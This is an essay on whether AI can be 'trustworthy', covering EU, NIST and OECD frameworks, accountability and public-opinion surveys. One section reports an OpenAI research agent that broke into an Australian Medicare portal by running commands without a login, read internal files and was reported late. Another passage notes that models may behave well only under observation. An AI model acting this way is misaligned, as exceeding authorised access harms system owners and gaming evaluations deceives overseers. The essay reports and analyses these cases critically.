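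This is consistent, but it makes the account much less useful for policy. Hospital managers who want to save money could order a system whose function is to reduce follow-up scans. If it did so dependably, it would be a trustworthy scan-reducing system on this account. The EU expert group and NIST included fairness on their lists partly to exclude systems that do their job well at some group's expense.

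The meaning of "obligation" is also in question, because a heart that stops beating has not wronged anyone. Dong-yong Choi objected that an AI system's having a function doesn't imply that it is obliged to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion replied that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs violates no obligation. This narrows the obligation but doesn't show that anyone could blame the satnav for a breach.

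Kelp and Simion have a better argument about betrayal, which uses Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but if he doesn't, you can be disappointed but not betrayed, because he doesn't owe them to you. You can be betrayed only if you were entitled to what you expected. Since norms govern how AI systems should work, Kelp and Simion don't find it absurd that an AI system could betray someone.

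Under the norms, the patient can reasonably expect diagnostic software to recognize an obvious tumour. If it can't, her complaint is against the company that sold it, and perhaps against the regulator that allowed it on the market, since the software itself owes her nothing.

Kelp and Simion also think philosophers need a theory that allows current AI to be trustworthy, because some systems are better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and people who don't trust those systems may refuse to rely on them. That harm would be real, but good evidence of accuracy, from someone the patient has reason to believe, would address it without a theory that the software itself deserves trust.

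### Trusting people through the software

Philip Nickel keeps the idea of obligation but assigns it to people who can bear it. As Durán and Pozzi explain his view, a doctor who lets an AI system answer a medical question gives it some of her own discretion and expects it to work as it ought to. The system's designers and developers have the duty to fulfil that expectation. Sutrop holds that when people speak of trusting AI, they really mean trusting the individuals and institutions responsible for it.

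Durán and Pozzi object that systems which learn can behave in ways their developers didn't foresee, so it is unclear how a misdiagnosis could be a breach of trust by the developers. This objection seems answerable, because a company knows there will be errors even if it can't foresee each one, and the patient can trust it to look for them and admit to those it finds. Ryan similarly argues that companies remain responsible for their products when the products behave unexpectedly, and that AI's greater autonomy doesn't change this.

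In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Song (2023) extends the idea to everyone around the system. On this account, trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people and institutions, which is close to the EU expert group's picture of a sociotechnical system. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can be systematically unjust even if every person in it acts with good will and every machine is reliable.

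That could happen in the hospital. The company may have tested its software on the only scans it could obtain, the hospital may have bought it in good faith, and the doctor may have followed the instructions, but older women's tumours go unnoticed because nobody had the job of comparing results by age. Even if all the actors are trustworthy, as the expert group asks, somebody needs to check how the whole arrangement affects patients.

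Hospitals can act before philosophers agree on these questions. Starke and Ienca (2022), in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, adopt a definition of trust close to Nickel's and examine how trust goes wrong, paying particular attention to people's reasons for trusting. A patient might trust a competent physician only because he is a distant friend of her sister-in-law. A doctor might trust an accurate AI system only because it is convenient to use. Both are lucky, because the same reasons could lead them to trust a charlatan or a badly tested product. Of the four ways of trusting that Starke and Ienca distinguish, only trusting something trustworthy for a good reason is sound.

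This is a useful correction to the idea that trust is well placed whenever its object deserves it. It also applies to regulators' marks, since a patient who trusts a good system because of a mark that covers something else has also been lucky.

### Whether AI agents change the argument

Most of these examples involve systems that do one thing. Ryan explicitly limited his argument to "narrow AI", built for specific tasks, because he considered anything more general speculative in 2020. AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on someone's behalf, fit the "narrow" description less well. *In AI We Trust*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Ryan's paper, had already suggested that the answer to whether we can trust AI should be "not yet" instead of "no".

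Suppose the hospital gives an agent the job of arranging follow-up appointments. It reads the patient's records, writes to her, negotiates with another clinic and books a second scan. The three things named in the second premise then come apart:

| What trust may require | The system that rated her scan | The agent that arranges her follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | None that matter to her | It pursues goals, possibly including some that nobody intended, but this doesn't show that it cares about her |
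| Commitments | None | It can write "I will confirm by Friday", but the hospital has to make sure that somebody does |
| Responsibility | None | None: it has no money or licence to lose, and the hospital or the developer must answer for it |

Agents weaken the premise most with regard to motives. Testing the diagnostic system on ten thousand scans helps predict how it will do on the next one, provided the patients and scanners are similar, because the system doesn't try to look good in tests, as an agent might. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. To predict what such a system will do when nobody is testing it, people need to know something about the goals it pursues. It seems natural to call an agent that behaves well only under observation "untrustworthy", since "unreliable" misses part of what is wrong with it.

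Durán and Pozzi report that Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI, using the example of a Berlin key, which a resident can't remove from the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps get people to lock up, it is an agent in a weak sense. But agency that even a key can have provides little basis for trust. Lewis and Marsh argue that denying that AI can have agency and intentions would be unjustified human exceptionalism. They may be right, and their case is stronger for a planning agent than for a key. Still, the employer in Potter's example has motives, and his staff can use them to predict his behavior without trusting him.

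AI agents don't change who is responsible. If an agent cancels a patient's second scan to shorten the waiting list, the hospital can switch the agent off or replace it, but that doesn't give her a meaningful apology or compensation. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI, not the agent, owed the government an explanation.

Bryson's concern about blame becomes more pressing as AI systems become more autonomous, because "the agent decided" is a more plausible excuse than "the software gave a low score". Ryan makes the same point about self-driving cars. If manufacturers could blame crashes on the car's decision-making, they would probably develop and sell cars faster, and people would be less safe.

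So the second premise needs narrower wording for AI agents. They may have something like motives, which people have good reason to investigate, but they can't answer for what they do, so the normative version of the objection still holds.

### What would have to change in the documents

Even if the objection succeeds, it is unclear how much of a framework is wrong. One test is to replace "trustworthy" and similar words with plainer ones wherever they describe an AI system and see whether anyone's duties change.

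| Text | A plainer version | Would the duties change? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Guidelines: "trustworthy AI" | "Lawful, ethical and robust AI" | No |
| EU Guidelines: accountability as a requirement for AI systems | "A named organization must answer for the system and provide redress" | Yes, because somebody has to be named |
| EU AI Act, Article 1: the uptake of "trustworthy" AI | "AI that meets this Act's requirements" | No |
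| NIST: an "accountable and transparent" AI system | "A system with good records, and an organization that must answer for it" | Yes, for the same reason |
| OECD: AI actors should be accountable | No change needed | No |

In the two rows about "trustworthy" AI, only the wording is at fault. The company would still have to test its software for bias, and the hospital would still have to supervise it. The EU group had also conceded in its glossary that trust is not usually ascribed to machines. Ryan identifies three objects of trust in the Guidelines: the technology, the people and organizations behind it, and the surrounding sociotechnical system. He objects only to trusting the technology, and he quotes the Guidelines' call for accountability mechanisms to support his own position.

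The fault is more serious where a framework describes an AI system as accountable, because a hospital and its supplier can then each assume that the other must answer to the patient. The objection here is about a missing duty, and replacing the word "trustworthy" wouldn't assign that duty to anyone.

The EU group and NIST can't fully avoid the objection by widening the object of trust, either, because the EU's sociotechnical system can't answer for what it does as a whole, even though the people and companies within it can answer for what they do. A patient who trusts "the system" in this broad sense has nobody to complain to unless the framework says which organization must deal with her complaint. The IEEE's Anja Kaspersen, quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), describes trust as "how institutions and societies navigate uncertainty". That may be true of society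 in general, but the patient needs to know whom to contact and how.

Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and place more emphasis on the trustworthiness of the organizations that use it. The emphasis on organizations is good advice, but the change of term could do some harm, because reliability is only part of what the frameworks require. NIST, for instance, lists seven characteristics, and reliability is half of one of them, "valid and reliable". A company required only to make its system "reliable" might stop checking whether it was fair. Metzinger's warning about robust AI in the hands of bad organizations applies equally to reliable AI.

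A better option is to keep the list and state its purpose. *Trust by Design?*, a policy brief on military AI, keeps the word "trust" but explains it as reliance demonstrably justified through testable properties, enforceable processes and accountable actors. A hospital could do this without waiting for anyone to revise a framework. Instead of telling patients that it uses trustworthy AI, the hospital could give them a leaflet that states the software's miss rate there, names the doctor who can overrule it, and says who will investigate its errors.

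## The objection that trust, trustworthiness and accountability are run together

A leaflet like that would be useful even to a patient who read it and refused to have the software used on her scan. Many writers of AI guidelines want more than an informed choice from her. They want AI to deserve trust and people to trust it, and critics object that they slide from the first aim to the second. Other critics raise an independent objection, that calling a system trustworthy or accountable may make it easier for the people behind it to avoid answering for it.

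### From deserving trust to getting it

Some of the evidence for the first charge comes from the verbs that guideline writers use about trust in AI. Reinhardt collected these verbs and found that the writers mostly want to build, foster, elevate, increase, inspire or reinforce trust. Only a few warn against blind or excessive trust, or suggest that there might be an "appropriate" level. Guideline writers also pay little attention to the possibility of people later withdrawing their trust.

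The Australian government's AI ethics framework, one of the documents in the survey, makes the typical argument that AI could improve people's well-being and lift the economy, but only if citizens trust AI applications. This is reasonable but incomplete. It values trust as a means to using AI, and people use a bad system as readily as a good one if they trust it.

Suppose a health service offers 1,000 patients an AI rating of their chest scans. The system works well at the hospitals 600 of them attend but misses too many tumours at the hospitals the other 400 attend. At first, half of the 600 and a quarter of the 400 accept the rating. The health service could pay for an advertising campaign that would raise acceptance to 90% in both groups. Or it could pay engineers to fix the system for 300 of the 400. If nobody told the patients about the repairs, they would accept or refuse the rating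 as before.

| | At the start | After the campaign | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who accept the rating | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| Patients who accept it where the system is bad | 100 | 360 | 25 |
| Patients who refuse it where the system is good | 300 | 60 | 525 |

The campaign more than triples the number of patients who depend on a bad system, while the repairs cut it by three quarters. Measuring only uptake would show a large gain from the campaign and none from the repairs. The repairs alone aren't enough, because 525 patients now refuse a rating that could help them, so policy writers are right to care about what patients believe. These patients need evidence about their own hospital, and the same kind of evidence would warn the 100 patients whose hospitals still have a bad system.

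Reinhardt attributes this conflation to guideline writers mostly taking the side of whoever wants to be trusted. They write as though a company could create trust by its own efforts, when the patient also has to grant it. They also rarely treat who developed a system, who trained it and on what data as relevant to trust, although a patient from a minority group might want to ask about this.

The word "trustworthy" has become overloaded. Reinhardt found it linked to privacy, fairness, environmental well-being, economic growth and much else, and argues that it risks becoming an umbrella term for everything people consider good. Writers who use the term rarely discuss what to do when these goods conflict. If a company made public the medical scans used to train its system, outsiders could check whether they included older women, but the patients would lose some privacy. Telling the company to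 be trustworthy doesn't help it choose between transparency and privacy.

Reinhardt points to a sociological account on which people rely on trust when understanding something would be too hard or take too many resources. On this account, transparency makes trust less necessary. A doctor who has compared a year of the software's ratings with biopsy results needs to trust it less than one who started using it yesterday. Reducing the need for trust is a good reason to be transparent, but the many guideline writers who recommend transparency as a way to increase trust may be measuring the wrong thing.

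The objection fits the European Commission's 2020 White Paper well, since the Commission named lack of trust as a main obstacle to the uptake of AI. It hardly applies to the American state laws, whose purpose is to prevent catastrophes and inform the public.

### Moving responsibility onto the software

The charge about blame starts from the view that only people, or perhaps groups of people, can be trusted. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces this view through the philosophy of trust and argues that when policymakers call AI trustworthy, they credit it with human qualities, such as good will or the ability to make a commitment. People may then credit it with responsibilities too. Freiman warns that because AI can't be held responsible, this could damage the social structures for accountability and liability.

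The argument depends on a prediction about how people will behave, which the philosophy of trust can't establish by itself. Freiman also describes a weaker version of the human-centred view, on which people trust technology but, on closer inspection, also trust the people and institutions behind it. Someone with this view can call a bridge trustworthy and still know that its builders must answer for a collapse. Courts are also unlikely to base liability for a missed tumour on whether a policy document called the software trustworthy.

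The damage is more likely to happen earlier, when a hospital's managers write contracts and job descriptions that make no one responsible for investigating the software's errors. The patient would discover this only when she complained.

If the word itself moved responsibility away from people, frameworks that call AI trustworthy should generally fail to say who must answer for it. In fact they vary:

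| Text | What it describes as trustworthy or accountable | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Guidelines, accountability requirement | AI systems | Nobody in particular, though there should be mechanisms to ensure responsibility |
| NIST's Framework | AI systems | Organizations, which decide for themselves who is responsible for what |
| OECD Principles | AI is trustworthy; AI actors are accountable | Each AI actor, according to its role |
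| EU AI Act | AI | The provider, which signs a declaration, and the deployer, which must assign competent people to oversight |

The AI Act is a counterexample to the strong form of the objection, because it promotes "trustworthy" AI in Article 1 and still requires a particular company to take responsibility for each high-risk system. The objection applies much better to the Guidelines' accountability requirement. Its force depends on whether the writers assigned the duty to someone. Freiman expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to survive anyway and urges ethicists to study distrust and shifts in power, which seems a better use of their time than trying to abolish the phrase.

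A rule can be more specific than any in the table. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has appointed one of its general managers as its accountable official for AI under a government standard. It publishes an email address for enquiries. The official oversees high-risk uses of AI and makes sure the agency follows government policies and ethical guidelines. The role covers the AI that the agency itself uses, but in June 2026 another organization's AI agent broke into one of Services Australia's websites.

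### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI had assigned an internal AI agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

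According to OpenAI's email to the agency, the model had discovered that the server would run commands typed into the portal's public interface without a login. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
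| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

The last date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

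Three different things went wrong, and the word "trustworthy" covers them unevenly.

The first was the system, an agent that had a legitimate task and pursued it by unauthorized means. The *Terms of Reference* that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) wrote for a government review describe this as "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". The EU group's requirement that AI be lawful and robust would cover it, as would much of NIST's list. But Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. A check before sale, like the AI Act's conformity assessment, would not have caught the problem, because OpenAI wasn't selling the model. The portal also had an ordinary computer security fault.

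The second was the company's conduct. OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards reach the internet, took weeks to notice what it had done, and then waited another 29 days to tell the agency. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. That might justify delaying a full report, but not withholding a warning, since the agency was meanwhile running a portal that OpenAI knew how to enter. Whether "trustworthy" covers this failure depends on the framework. The EU group's introduction extends trustworthiness to the people behind an AI system, and the ISO/IEC definition can apply to an organization. A list of system characteristics could at best cover the failure indirectly, and improving the agent would not have made OpenAI report faster.

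The third was the government's ability to demand an account. For 83 days it didn't know there was anything to ask about. Australia's parliament, police and security agencies could in principle have served as Bovens's forum, but none of them could begin without that information. The government then added its own delay, as the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. No description of a trustworthy AI system would have covered this failure. The EU group did include oversight mechanisms in its footnote on sociotechnical systems, but it gave governments no right to receive incident reports.

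### Who got the blame

The breach also tests Freiman's prediction. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a government press release that blamed "a rogue AI agent". A company could easily use that phrase as an excuse, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained to OpenAI's chief executive, and a parliamentary inquiry questioned one of the company's executives. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls for prosecution.

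According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government's review suggested making it a crime for a company to be responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" if the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This offence would hold the company guilty for something the model did, so people can describe AI as an agent and still recognise who is responsible.

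This was an easy case, however, because one company had built the agent, run it and admitted what had happened, and the victim was a government, which could insist on an answer. Freiman's worry is more realistic for a missed tumour, where responsibility is spread across many people (Bovens's "problem of many hands") and the patient has far less power to insist on one.

OpenAI's response uses "accountability" and "trust" in their looser senses. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized and wrote that it would "take accountability" partly by working with Australia on how developers and governments disclose and respond to such incidents. This work may be useful, and readiness to do it is part of what Bovens calls accountability as a virtue. In the narrower sense, however, an actor doesn't get to choose its own consequences, and an AI company might have wanted to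 help design the reporting rules anyway.

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon apologized and said that the company had to "rebuild trust with the Australian people". He said OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, review its agents' tests back to November 2025, and monitor the training of new models more closely. These changes would make OpenAI more trustworthy if it carried them out, whether or not Australians came to trust it.

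The hearing was a weak form of accountability in Bovens's sense. Members of parliament could question Kwon, and the consequences included bad publicity. Legal consequences were less certain. In November, Albanese didn't directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

### How accountability and trust can support each other

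Frameworks may have a good reason to discuss trust and accountability together, because accountability can supply the evidence people need to place trust well. Before the hearing, Australians had little reason to think about how fast OpenAI reports incidents. They now know that it took 29 days to report this one after recording it, and that it has promised to do better. If another breach occurs, they can check the reporting dates against that promise. The same process also showed how slowly the news had travelled through government, because the minister responsible tabled the emails and text messages after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

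But the evidence has to reach the people whose trust is wanted. When the government published the review's 18 recommendations in November, it withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, still said the report showed that Australia had really good cybersecurity protections, and that Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence about that". Australians had to take his word for it, although he may have been right, and a government shouldn't publish a guide to its own weaknesses. Reinhardt describes this shift from having reasons for trust to asking for trust.

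Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, offers a different defence of treating these things together. Bareis argues that trust in AI has four dimensions, and that regulators who concentrate on the technology miss most of them:

- **The AI as users experience it.** People approach it as a "quasi-other", something a little like another person.
- **The network of actors around it.** This runs from programmers to the companies that control platforms.
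- **Governance.** Regulators try to reduce people's uncertainty and have to decide between conflicting values.
- **Narratives and rhetoric.** What companies, politicians and the media say about AI affects how people understand it and how governments regulate it.

The breach involved what people called a rogue agent, a company that ran it without the usual safeguards, and rules that gave nobody a deadline. OpenAI called the result "a new kind of cyber incident", which may be accurate but also makes the company's slow response sound more forgivable. An assessment of the agent's software alone would have missed most of what angered the Australian government.

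The scheme is a good guide to what an investigator should examine. It is less helpful to someone deciding whom to trust, and Bareis says the aim is to set out what an assessment of trustworthiness must consider, without making one. Linked objects can still deserve different amounts of trust. After the hearing, an Australian might reasonably have trusted OpenAI to report the next breach but not trusted its internal agents to stay out of government websites.

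Bareis also adds to the first charge, arguing that the EU's approach is slightly circular. In this account, AI is supposed to be trustworthy because it has gone through the EU's conformity system, and the EU presents that system as trustworthy without explaining what trust means. Bareis says the whole regulatory framework lacks a definition of trust. This is true of the AI Act, but the expert group's voluntary Guidelines did borrow a definition.

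### Rules that assume nobody is trustworthy

Bareis notes that distrust can lead people to reject useful products and boycott their makers, but that citizens who voice it can also act as a watchdog. Johann Laux, one of the critics who argued that the AI Act reduces trustworthiness to acceptable risk, goes further and wants to build distrust into the rules on human oversight of AI. He argues that these rules should be written on the assumption that overseers, like the systems they supervise, will fail. Laws often rely on overseers to catch a system's mistakes, but overseers may lack the necessary skill or have reasons to look away.

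The idea comes from democratic theory. Even a government that voters like has a constitutionally limited term, and courts can overturn its decisions. Laux draws on this tradition for principles of AI oversight, such as requiring overseers to justify what they do and making important decisions collectively. Designing rules on the assumption that everyone is fallible can give people better grounds for trusting the result.

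In the patient's hospital, this might mean that a second radiologist rereads a random sample of the scans that both the software and the doctor called harmless, even if nobody suspects the doctor of anything. If the doctor had begun to agree with the software out of habit, the rereading would probably reveal it within months. If not, the patient would have better evidence that her doctor was paying attention.

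Institutionalised distrust has drawbacks. The second radiologist could have been reading new scans, and a doctor who knows someone may check her work might take less care over it. Checks can also turn into formalities, as when the second radiologist simply signs the first one's report. Institutionalised distrust also depends on the checkers not all making the same mistake. If both radiologists have learned from the software what a harmless shadow looks like, the second reading adds little.

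### Whether accountability can replace trust

Bryson wants accountability to make trust in AI unnecessary. As Freiman summarizes the argument, people already run complex, autonomous institutions that can still be held accountable for what they do. Carmakers, for instance, have to answer for crashes involving their self-driving cars.

The argument is persuasive about AI systems, but it leaves open how anyone finds out that there is something to answer for. The Medicare breach wasn't obvious, as a car crash usually is. The government learned of it because OpenAI searched through what it described as billions of agent runs and then sent an email. Accountability began with the company's honesty, which came late. Until then, Australians had been depending on OpenAI to look for such incidents and report them, though most didn't know it.

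A legal deadline for reporting incidents would help. The review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, and the government accepted all its recommendations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this doesn't yet create a duty. Ministers also plan a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". But if the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, it does nothing about companies that don't look for incidents. Heavy penalties for incidents could even discourage companies from looking, so it would make sense to punish concealment and failure to search more severely than an accident that the company promptly reports.

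Alternatively, outsiders could check the models. The planned regulator could also penalize companies that refuse independent checks, and the government's AI Safety Institute would carry out safety assessments. Australians would then depend less on OpenAI's honesty and more on the Institute's competence. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has already asked how anyone will know whether the people doing such work are competent. Another body could assess the assessors, but, as with accreditation, the last body in the chain would have no assessor of its own.

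So accountability moves trust to the overseer, but this can still be a considerable improvement. To trust a company, people have to believe that it will act against its own commercial interests when necessary. A public institute with no product to sell doesn't have that conflict, though it may have others, for example if its minister wants foreign investment. Overseers can also watch one another. In Australia, the government investigated OpenAI while a senator obtained documents about the government. People don't need to trust each body completely if they can expect another to notice when it fails.

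Accountability can't replace trust in whoever is in a position to discover the problem first. In June, OpenAI was in that position, and Services Australia might have been if it had spotted the intrusion in its own systems. In the patient's hospital, it could be a radiologist who notices that the software keeps missing tumours in older women. Courts, regulators and parliaments can do a great deal with that information, but only if someone looks for it and passes it on.

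## Whom people trust when they are asked about AI

Frameworks that aim to increase the use of AI assume that the public will notice when companies and regulators do their work well. They assume that people will trust AI more when it is more trustworthy, and use it more when they trust it. The argument in the European Commission's White Paper depends on both steps, because it blames low uptake on a lack of trust. But either step could fail even if the other holds. A patient with a shadow on her lung might trust a diagnostic system because of a label that gives her no information about it. She might also accept the system's rating without trusting it, because the hospital uses it on everyone.

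### Systems, makers and regulators

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study, with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Each respondent read about one randomly chosen kind of AI and said how willing they were to trust it. Overall, 46% were willing, 35% unwilling and 19% neither. Willingness was highest for AI in health care, at 52%.

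Survey respondents also rated their confidence in various organizations "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". The table shows the share willing to trust AI systems and the share with moderate or high confidence in each kind of organization.

| Object | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Universities and research institutions | 85% | 88% |
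| Health care institutions | 78% | 80% |
| Big technology companies | 64% | 84% |
| Commercial organizations | 60% | 75% |
| National government | 58% | 65% |

People in advanced economies seem to trust technology companies much more than AI, but this depends on how one counts "moderate" confidence. Only 30% have high confidence in these companies, and only 26% in their government. Comparing organizations with each other is more informative than comparing companies with AI, because people were asked the same question about every organization. A patient, for example, is more likely to have confidence in her hospital than in the company that supplied its software.

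Trusting a government to use AI well is also different from trusting it to regulate AI. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, reports that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. Answers also depend on which regulators a survey offers. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trust independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Yet when Gillespie and colleagues offered people in 47 countries five forms of regulation, a dedicated independent AI regulator got the least support, at 64%, perhaps because many respondents pictured another government agency.

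Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Those feelings are about AI in general, and someone can be nervous about AI but trust a particular product. A question about advertising is more relevant to the object of trust. Across the 32 countries, 46% said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers on the platform influenced its answers. These people apparently care about both how well a tool works and whose interests it serves.

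### What one question can measure

Asking about "trust in AI" with the same wording each time can show whether answers change, but not whom or what people had in mind. Some surveys avoid this problem by naming the object. YouGov (2026) asks Americans, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) uses data from the polling firm Morning Consult, which asks whether people trust an AI brand "to do the right thing". That wording is closer to Baier's idea of trust than a question about accuracy would be, but the object still isn't entirely clear because a brand can be both a product and a company.

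Trust in AI depends on the task as much as on the object of trust. Gillespie and colleagues measured trust partly as willingness to rely on a system's output and partly as willingness to share information with it. A patient might let software read her scan but refuse to let the company keep it, and averaging her two answers would hide the difference. In the same survey, 65% of people thought AI systems were technically able to provide accurate output and a helpful service, but 52% thought they were safe and ethically sound.

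None of these questions can show whether the trust is well placed.

### Whether trustworthiness produces trust

In the Melbourne study, 58% of people overall saw AI systems as trustworthy, but only 46% were willing to trust them. This gives some reason to doubt that people automatically trust systems they see as trustworthy.

Trends over time also fit the assumption poorly. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, although AI became far more capable in those years. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people who used AI more learned about its limitations as well as its strengths. If so, their trust may have become better placed as it fell.

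New laws don't seem to have reassured people much. Across the same countries, the average rating of whether current regulation was adequate did not change. In Germany, the share who considered it adequate fell from 41% to 31%, even though the EU adopted the AI Act in the meantime. The Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so these results don't show how enforcement would affect opinion. But most people may not notice enforcement either, because 83% of respondents in the full survey were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country.

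In the study's statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust was a combination of believing that existing safeguards are adequate and having confidence in the organizations that develop and use AI. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits. This main result is hard to interpret because people who have never heard of a law can't be judging its quality. Their answers may reflect a general optimism about institutions, or about AI, that better laws would do little to change.

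When asked directly, 83% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if organizations had measures such as monitoring and human oversight. Independent assurance by a third party was the least popular of the eight measures, though 74% still said it would help. Experiments are a better guide than these answers, because respondents are predicting their own reactions, and those who want to sound sensible are unlikely to say that monitoring makes no difference to them.

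### What labels do

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) ran an early study of whether labels affect trust in AI. They showed 302 people, chosen to match the census, six imaginary uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, hiring and music recommendations. An existing Swiss label for digital services, based on an audit against 35 criteria, raised both trust in the AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. However, the same people judged the AI with and without the label, so they could easily guess what the researchers were testing.

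The researchers also interviewed 12 people and found that a label could ease worries about privacy but did less for worries about performance. This reaction seems sensible, since the label's reliability criteria include keeping the service running, while a patient mainly wants to know how many tumours the software misses.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a label with several traffic-light-coloured levels, based on the EU expert group's seven requirements. The 100 participants saw imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Better ratings increased their trust, their intention to use the products and the amount they thought the products were worth. The ratings didn't change their opinion of the brands, which suggests that people can trust a product more without thinking better of its maker.

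Participants rated products without a label about as highly as those with a middling label. If labels were voluntary, the maker of a poor product would therefore do better to leave the label off. A regulator that wanted labels to warn people about poor products would have to make them compulsory.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) got a different result. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group had an AI adviser with no assurance. The second had an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a German body well known for car inspections. The third had an AI adviser that was mathematically proven to work correctly, and the fourth had a certified human adviser.

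| | AI, no assurance | AI, certified | AI, proven | Human, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |

Certification and proof did not increase trust in the AI. The type of assurance explained about 0.3% of the variation in trust, and the differences in investment among the three AI groups could easily be due to chance. The proof made people feel they understood the adviser better, although it contained little information about how the adviser worked.

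One possible explanation is the "trust tipping point", a theory described in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which reviews the mixed evidence on labels. It holds that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little for those at either extreme. But the adviser without any assurance scored 3.16 out of 5, close to the middle of the scale, so by that account a label should have helped. A simpler explanation is that Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification ensured proper standards and processes, but not that the adviser functioned correctly. Few companies would state this limit beside their certificate, so labels in shops may raise trust more than this one did.

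None of these experiments tested whether a label helps people tell good systems from bad ones. Pfeuffer, like Scharowski and colleagues, used imaginary products, so a false label would have raised trust just as much as a true one. Tausch and colleagues came closest by telling half the participants, after the first round of questions, that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. This changed trust substantially, and much more than the certificate or the proof had. But the researchers assigned the gains and losses at random, so these figures did not indicate which adviser was better.

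A proper test of a label would compare accurate and inaccurate versions of the same system, each with and without the label, and measure whether the label leads people to rely more on the accurate one. This would matter more in hospitals than for investments, because investors can check their balance every month, but patients rarely see results in time.

### Whether trust produces use

People who trust AI use it more. In the Melbourne study, the correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so each statistically accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other. The researchers say such correlations don't establish causes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people who are more familiar with AI tend to trust it more. So using AI may lead people to trust it, or both may depend on something else, such as training or income.

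Some countries depart from the general pattern. In Finland, 25% of people were willing to trust AI, the lowest share of all 47 countries, but 55% used it at least every few months. In Hungary, more than half were willing to trust it and 50% used it that often.

Use has also grown while trust has fallen. In the 17 countries with earlier data, willingness to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% between 2022 and 2024, while the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. The fall in trust didn't stop use from growing, though it may have slowed the growth.

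Experiments could settle the direction of causation, but there is little evidence so far. In the robo-adviser study, people who reported more trust had invested more. But they answered the trust questions after choosing how much to invest, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their choice.

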